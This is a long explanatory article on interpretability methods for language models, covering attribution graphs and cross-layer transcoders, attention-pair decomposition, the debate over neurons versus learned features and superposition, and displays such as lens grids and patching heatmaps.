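In this formula, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector along which the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ describes how residual connections and frozen attention heads carry a vector from layer $\ell$ to the target. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges.

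A target's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2.0 to a "Texas" feature. A "state" feature contributes 0.7 and an error node −0.2, for a total of 2.5. If the threshold is 1, the "Texas" feature is active at 2.5. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace can't go back past them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take absolute values and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. They then add up the influence along all paths, using the same matrix series that Walker and Ewetz use for tokens. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and reduces the share of the behaviour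 explained by about 20%.

The table shows the effect of different settings on a prompt that asks for an acronym.

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This completeness score is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, with pruned nodes counted as errors. (In research on circuits, "completeness" usually means how much of a behaviour survives when the circuit is removed.) The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. In one example, before pruning, the CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

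Researchers still use these scores to compare training methods. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers within a fixed total. With 360 active features per token, it beat a fixed allocation per layer by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on completeness, averaged over 100 prompts. A JumpReLU transcoder came second on the replacement score even though its reconstruction was the worst of the four methods tested. It had 452 active features per token, which gave influence more paths to follow. The scores are therefore hard to compare between methods with different numbers of active features.

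The name "replacement score" is also misleading. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the score as a measure of reconstruction because it comes from a graph whose errors have been corrected. Testing replacement requires running the whole model without the corrections and comparing its output with the original's, as in the 50% result.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion of "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They labelled the features in the graph and manually grouped those with related meanings and similar roles. One "Texas" feature, for example, responds mainly to law and government in Texas, but the legal part of its meaning hardly matters on this prompt.

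The graph has two main paths. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote a group labelled "say Austin". "Capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups also raise the logit of "Austin" directly. The graph also includes the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a late feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" where it is the likely next word.

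To test this account, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model by setting each feature in the group to a negative multiple of its usual activation.

- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
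- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give completions that weren't capitals.

To replace "Texas" with "California", which made the model answer "Sacramento", the researchers found the "California" features in a second graph, built for the same prompt with "Oakland" as the city. They also tried other replacements, and some that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is the best evidence of these because it changed the model's output to a specific answer that the graph predicted. The effects on other features are weaker evidence. The researchers hold MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so within that range a feature's direct effect on the next one must agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the real test is whether effects further along the path also match. They also suspect that they need to set features to negative values,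 rather than zero, because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

A similar division of labour appears in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *ADAG* traced a question-and-answer version of the prompt and steered each group of units in the graph. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with 93% probability. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group reduced the probability of "Austin" to 53% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22% and "Atlanta" to 12%. Steering many of the other groups, including some about other states, had almost no effect.

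### When the graphs don't help

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even these cases cover only a small part of the model's computation. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and takes a long time to read.

Frozen attention is one reason attribution graphs fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why attention heads attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

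Error nodes can hide the computation as well. When a user asked for malware in a message with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Text this unusual is rare in a CLT's training data, so the method is probably least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what switched those features off. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that requires some idea of what to look for.

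Some features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger CLTs had even narrower features. Adding features improves the reconstruction but can therefore make it harder to recognise the same mechanism on another prompt.

Training a CLT takes a lot of computation up front. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. A trained CLT can then be used on any number of prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, graphs the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B using a public CLT with about 2.5 million features.

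### Why does a head attend where it does?

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention. Like ACC++, their method splits a head's attention score into a sum of terms. Here each term belongs to a pair of SAE features, one at the current position (the query side) and one at the position the head might attend to (the key side):

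$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,\,j} a_i\,b_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{terms for the SAE's biases and errors}$$

In this formula, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the two features' activations, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix for computing attention scores. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and examine the largest.

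On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" combine two rules: they attend to any name, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads have already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching "first name" features on that token with "title before a name" features on "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side in 3 to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

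They needed that many heads because other heads take over when some stop attending, as the backup heads do in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many were enough.

In the multiple-choice example, the model's answer depended on "correct answer" features on the text of option B. When the researchers weakened these features and added them to another option, the answer changed. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", inhibiting "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms of "small".

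A graph also has to show which head carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders, because an edge can span many layers and each layer offers a choice of heads. With 32 heads per layer, two features ten layers apart have more than $10^{15}$ possible routes between them, even without counting intermediate positions. Kamath and colleagues put an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. Head *h* then contributes

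$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\,v_s\big)\cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

to the edge from feature *s* at position $p_s$ to feature *t* at position $p_t$, where $O_hV_h$ is the head's copying matrix.

However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question. The method explains attention scores but not how positions compete in the softmax. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

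*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* tries to make the pairs easier to interpret by splitting the space shared by queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts. In large language models, it found parts for semantic categories and for binding (tracking which items belong together).

Another approach is to change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further to make its attention sparse. Explaining 90% of an edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads on average than in ordinary GPT-2. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads were enough instead of more than forty, and the time per graph fell from hours to minutes. However, such a graph explains the retrained model, whose mechanisms may differ from the original's.

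### Replacing the attention layers too

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces attention layers with a trained substitute, as transcoders do for MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the substitute Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their reason for using it is "attention superposition", the idea that one attention behaviour can be spread over several heads while each head mixes several behaviours. Each of Lorsa's thousands of small heads writes along a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. A Lorsa head is therefore similar to a transcoder feature, except that the head moves information between positions.

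In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers replaced the attention blocks of a two-layer transformer with Lorsa and its MLP blocks with transcoders. The resulting graph showed how the model continues a repeated sequence, but the model was too small for them to find much else.

They have since built what they call complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in April that users of the public website Neuronpedia could generate graphs from these models, and gave a new graph of the Dallas prompt as an example. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each attention node comes with the features, and the pairs of query and key features, that contributed most to which position it attended to. A user can therefore see in one graph both what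 information moved and why.

But replacing more of the model adds more error. Kamath and colleagues tried a trained substitute for attention layers, and SAEs on those layers' outputs, before choosing residual-stream SAEs. With both alternatives, errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. Lorsa has a different design, but its graphs could have the same problem. A small share of influence from error nodes would be more convincing evidence for a graph than a readable path.

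### A replication on a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested CLTs on a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. On average, 79 features were active per token, and its token accuracy was 59%. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely tokens. They then changed the starting year and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the logit of every possible end year.

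The most influential features promoted larger numbers, but some hardly depended on the starting year. One in layer 8 strongly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Others were more like entries in a lookup table, including one that contributed only when the starting year was 11. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, apparently the opposite of what the task requires.

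The graph also led to a feature nobody had been looking for, which promoted even numbers when the starting year was odd. In ordinary text, this feature was most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as on "and" in "pros and cons".

The replication supports the claim that CLTs find relevant, interpretable features with little manual work. It is weaker evidence that CLTs recover the model's own mechanism, because the features gave a less clear picture than the neurons did. Goodfire suggests that selecting features from a single prompt may be part of the reason, and that measuring each feature's direct effect on the logits ignores how features work together. The researchers also hand-picked the features they describe and didn't test them by intervention.

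### Can the weights be read without a prompt?

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but some of the weights used to build it are the same for every prompt. If feature *s* writes the vectors $d_s^{\,\ell}$ and feature *t* reads along $e_t$, their direct connection through the residual stream has a fixed "virtual weight".

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

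These weights are hard to read as a wiring diagram of the replacement model. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions overlap and almost every pair has some connection. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

Multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together improved the results by removing many unrelated connections. But it also gave some tiny weights great importance, and it handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active alongside it. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task also helped. Among features active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense, such as those from "6 + 9" features to "say a number ending in 5".

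Connections that have no effect or do harm are called interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for its MLP and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in total. They then scored weights in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss (its average prediction error) rises when one removes the weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

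$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\;\underset{\text{text}}{\text{average}}\;\text{Var}_p(a)$$

Here *a* lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, and the variance weights tokens by their output probabilities *p*. A contribution that raises every logit equally has no variance and therefore no effect. A large contribution to a token that stays very improbable also has almost no effect.

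To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh it, so its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN", and its small effect makes predictions worse. Ranking weights by size can therefore be misleading, but it isn't always. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to pieces of Chinese characters, as one would hope.

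Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats. But the remaining 15% are still about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average, so a better way of ranking them probably wouldn't make it possible to remove many more.

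The study examines a tiny model, and its measurements require too much computation to apply in full to large ones. Still, Turner and colleagues found clear interference even in the direct weights from input tokens to output tokens, which don't depend on a transcoder. They conclude that reading a model's weights without a prompt requires removing interference, but that this is not enough, and that looking for different units in which far fewer weights matter is more promising.

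## Can a model's own neurons replace learned features?

Learned features require training a second network, and part of every trace ends in error nodes. A model's own neurons have neither problem, since they come with the model and their contributions add up exactly to each MLP's output. Most researchers gave up on neurons anyway. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) attributes this to three observations: single neurons are active on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

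### The older case against neurons

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Early surveys of whole models were just as discouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the share of interpretable neurons also depends on the architecture. In 2022, Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* reported that a different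 activation function substantially increased that share, with little or no loss in performance.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Barez and colleagues still give in their survey of November 2026. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons if it tolerates some interference between them. Suppose it represents three concepts with two neurons, along these directions:

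$$A = (1,\; 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\; 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\; -0.87)$$

A later layer reads each concept by taking the inner product of the activation with the concept's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only A is present, the layer correctly reads 1 for A and 0 for the others. If A and B are both present, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer reads 0.5 for each instead of 1. These errors matter little if the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron now responds to all three concepts and the second to two.

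Anthropic's interpretability researchers argue on the Transformer Circuits Thread that superposition arises naturally when each useful feature occurs in only a small part of the training data. This rarity also lets the model distinguish which features produced a given activation. If the researchers are right, the concepts have clear directions that don't line up with neurons, and training an SAE is a sensible way to find them.

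Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. A model could represent two concepts along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and don't interfere, and both neurons would still respond to both concepts. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this possibility, as well as nonlinear representations and compositional representations that don't consist of features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained the image model AlexNet more completely and understandably than neurons did. Principal components are always at right angles, so this is evidence against using neurons as the units of explanation, but not evidence for superposition.

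### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had tested the wrong units. The benchmark they built on treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons, but the output matrix mixes thousands of neurons into every coordinate. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before the matrix is applied.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sentence templates. A typical prompt is "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". For each template, they scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the number of the subject, and kept the units with the highest scores as the circuit. They then measured the logit difference between the two verb forms on 40 new pairs. Write *m*(*M*) for its average in the full model, *m*(*C*) for its average when every unit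 outside the circuit has its mean activation, *m*(*M*∖*C*) when only the circuit's units have theirs, and *m*(∅) when all units do:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. For example, if the full model's difference is 4 and the baseline is 0, a circuit that keeps 3.8 on its own and leaves 0.2 when removed scores 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.05 for completeness.

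Arora and colleagues first scored the units with integrated gradients, using ten backward passes. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. They then switched to RelP, which freezes the nonlinear steps and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching the SAE features.

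RelP, like the R-lens, halves the gradient where the MLP multiplies two vectors, because otherwise a path's attribution would double at every MLP it passed through. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by itself. For an input of 3, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so input times gradient gives 18, twice the output. Halving the gradient makes the product 9, equal to the output. The simplifications affect only the scores, since Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

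The neurons they found also make sense for the task. At the subject and the preposition after it, most come from the middle layers and represent whether the noun is singular or plural. At the last noun, just before the verb, they come from very late layers and represent whether the verb is singular or plural.

Neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers scored them on single sentences instead of contrasting pairs. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they again did about as well as SAE features. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model or one set of SAEs, but it covers only one grammatical distinction in very regular sentences. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

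The paper makes no such numerical comparison with CLTs. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues compared CLT features only with neurons chosen by how active they were, and did not score neurons by their effect on the output.

### From Dallas to Austin through neurons

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions about state capitals. They attributed the sum of the five highest logits to individual neurons and kept each neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of the total. For the question about Dallas, this left 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

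The match is less exact than the names suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described as "words ending in 'un'". Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons based on their descriptions also makes it easier to find the groups one expects.

The interventions are better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. They chose the factor separately for each group, which made success more likely. But they also scaled a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, on all 50 questions. On most of them, this alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, which suggests that the neuron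 has a consistent role.

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so researchers can interpret it by its output as well as by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap read these output vectors with the J-lens. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found a neuron in layer 28 that contributes "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and its automated description doesn't mention "John", but its output has a single interpretation.

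They used this approach, along with interventions that switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, to re-examine all three objections:

- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The model recalled facts through several paths, each of them readable.

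The first finding addresses only part of the original objection. If we know that a neuron promotes "John", we know what it contributed to an answer but not why it was active, and a trace has to account for both. The J-lens also works best for concepts with a single-token name, so it may miss part of what a neuron contributes.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

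### Are neural networks already clean?

Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, goes further and argues that superposition was a misreading of the evidence. The argument starts with InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as all cars where a larger version had separate neurons for different kinds. Superposition would predict that they combine unrelated concepts.

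On this view, when a neuron responds to apparently unrelated inputs, those inputs are usually linked by how the neuron developed during training. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization.

In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. These numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the percentages as a rough guide.

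The essay also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and refers to a companion paper for details. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, so the claim about much larger models still rests mainly on the essay.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped each neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were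 polysemantic.

They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that any simulation could have restored.
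- **Writing text.** Passages written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is the most convincing, because a description that only summarised known examples would probably not produce stronger examples. The detection score is less informative, since even a vague description can distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text.

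### Do the weak activations matter?

Looking mainly at strong activations favours neurons. In the superposition example with two neurons, the first neuron activates at 1 for concept A and at −0.5 for B or C. Someone who examined only its strongest activations would conclude that it represents only A. A neuron whose strong activations all match one concept can therefore still be in superposition, so it matters whether the model can do without the weak activations.

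inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested this on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how many neurons it has to keep active per token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Within each of the four families of dense models, which don't use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

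| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so even the largest model needs about a fifth of its neurons. The figure for Goodfire's model also rises if we count the shared expert, a part of each layer that is active on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left intact. Under their rule, the model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all neurons together lowers this to 12%.

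These numbers mean that a full account of one token would involve far too many neurons to read, however clear each one is. They are consistent with the 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement, because preserving one choice between two verb forms is much easier than preserving predictions on ordinary text.

inneratom-ai also question why neurons in experts look so selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness there comes from sorting the inputs first. They haven't run this check on the model Goodfire tested.

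The choice of texts is another possible weakness. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of neurons should predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This is reasonable, since one of the main reasons for tracing models is to find the causes of unexpected behaviour. Learned features have the same weakness, as the error nodes on the scrambled malware request given to Claude showed.

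Superposition could exist in one part of a model and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors thinks that having it everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into subcomponents found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there were neurons, whereas we would expect more if there were superposition. If this is right, neurons are suitable units for MLPs, but researchers still need lenses or learned features to read the residual stream.

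### Comparing model families without dictionaries

Comparing models takes much less compute with neurons than with learned features. Each model needs its own CLT, which can take thousands of chip-hours to train, while neuron scores need only the weights and a few passes through the model. This is why inneratom-ai could cover 23 models in one study. Neuron circuits also don't depend on a trained dictionary, whereas a difference between two models' feature graphs may come from how their dictionaries were trained rather than from the models.

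Researchers still have to match neurons between models. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama has no counterpart with the same number in Gemma, so they have to compare what neurons do, using descriptions or interventions. Arora and colleagues used descriptions that already existed for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but researchers would have to produce new ones for a model that has none. Matching whole circuits is harder because, even within one model, the circuits for different prompts of the same task share few neurons.

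## How are traces displayed?

A trace of a short prompt can contain thousands of numbers, so researchers usually view it as a picture. Each kind of picture has settings, such as a colour scale or a cut-off for weak connections, that strongly affect what a reader sees.

### Lens grids

A lens produces a ranked list of tokens at every layer and position. The usual display is a grid with one row per position and one column per layer. Each cell shows the top token and is shaded by a value such as that token's probability or the entropy of the distribution (how spread out it is).

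*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that draws this grid with the logit lens. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the cell in the bottom right corner contains "Rome", the token the model is about to output. The last row shows how that prediction developed. The other rows also end in predictions, because the model predicts the next token at every position. The row for "is" ends with the model's prediction of what follows "The Colosseum is". "Colosseum" takes up four rows in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct because that model's tokeniser splits the word into four tokens.

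A display that shows only the top token can leave out the one a reader is looking for. In the same prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third at "Tower" in layer 20. Someone who saw only "France" might conclude that the model had not yet retrieved the city. PatchLens therefore opens a longer list of tokens when the user clicks on a cell.

The colour scale also affects which changes are visible. If a token rises from rank 50,000 to rank 20 between two layers while its probability goes from almost zero to 0.5%, shading by probability would barely change, but shading by the logarithm of the rank would change a lot. Large models also have too many layers for one screen. PatchLens fits 8 to 12, and Llama-3.1-405B has 126, so users display every second or every tenth layer and may miss a token that ranks first only in the skipped layers.

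The Jacobian-lens viewer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also lets the user pin a token to see a heatmap of its rank in every cell and a curve of its rank across the layers or positions. For the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", the pinned tokens include "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". The last two appear in neither the prompt nor Claude Sonnet 4.5's output. The pinned tokens rank high in the middle layers and lower in the last few.

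Pinning lets the user follow a word that never reaches the top of a list. But the user usually picks the words after looking at the readouts, so the curves can't show how many other words would have looked just as meaningful. Choosing the words beforehand, along with some unrelated ones for comparison, avoids this problem.

### Patching heatmaps

Activation patching results fit on the same grid. Each cell stands for a separate run of the model in which researchers swapped the vector at that layer and position, and its colour shows the effect on the output. If the effect is measured as the share of the logit difference recovered, 0 means the swap did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the answer. For a single position, a line plot of the effect against the layer is enough.

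Meng and colleagues' results for "The Space Needle is in downtown" would form two coloured bands, one at the last token of the subject up to the middle layers and one at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The residual stream carries information forward, so swapping it at any layer along the way has a similar effect, and a layer can fall within a band without doing anything important. The depth where one band fades and the other begins is more informative, because attention probably moved the information between the two positions at about that point.

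Many plotting programs stretch the colour range to fit the smallest and largest values in the data. A heatmap whose strongest effect is 0.05 then looks as striking as one that reaches 0.9, so readers should check the scale before they look at the pattern.

PatchLens lets users replace a single vector by dragging a cell from one grid to another. Dragging the layer-20 cell at "Tower" onto the last token of "Colosseum" changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris", and a third grid shows which cells changed. Each swap corresponds to one cell of a patching heatmap. This swap shows that the vector was enough to change this answer, but not whether other positions or layers would have worked too, or whether the same layer and position matter for other landmarks.

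### Can non-experts use these displays?

Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens for people with no background in the field. Ten of the 13 philosophy graduate students in an earlier workshop had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and participants had trouble connecting the grid to the model's residual stream.

In the main study, 32 non-experts used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that shows the architecture of GPT-2 at work. On a 13-question test about language models afterwards, the PatchLens group averaged 7.4 correct answers and the other group 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers for the PatchLens group to 0.3 more. The study doesn't establish which tool teaches more, but it rules out a sizeable advantage for PatchLens on this test.

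PatchLens users reported lower mental demand than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. They mentioned trouble with the interface more often but struggled with the concepts less often. Twenty-one PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one Transformer Explainer user. Part of this gap comes from the tools' design, since PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt and its tutorial suggests writing new ones.

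The questions covered only what both tools could teach, such as how a model generates text one token at a time. They did not test whether people could interpret a lens grid or a patch correctly, which remains unknown.

### Information-flow diagrams

Grids show values at each place in the model but not the connections between places. An information-flow diagram shows those connections, and it is the usual way to display the routes that Ferrando and Voita's method finds. The prompt's tokens run along the bottom, with the layers stacked above them. Vertical lines represent the residual stream or an MLP at one position, and slanted lines represent attention heads carrying information from an earlier position. A reader starts at the prediction in the top right corner and follows the lines down to the tokens that fed into it.

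The diagram includes only edges above a chosen importance threshold, so a missing edge means only that a contribution was small. Raising the threshold can make a complicated network look like a single path. A thick edge doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the answer, since the importance scores don't measure that.

### The attribution-graph page

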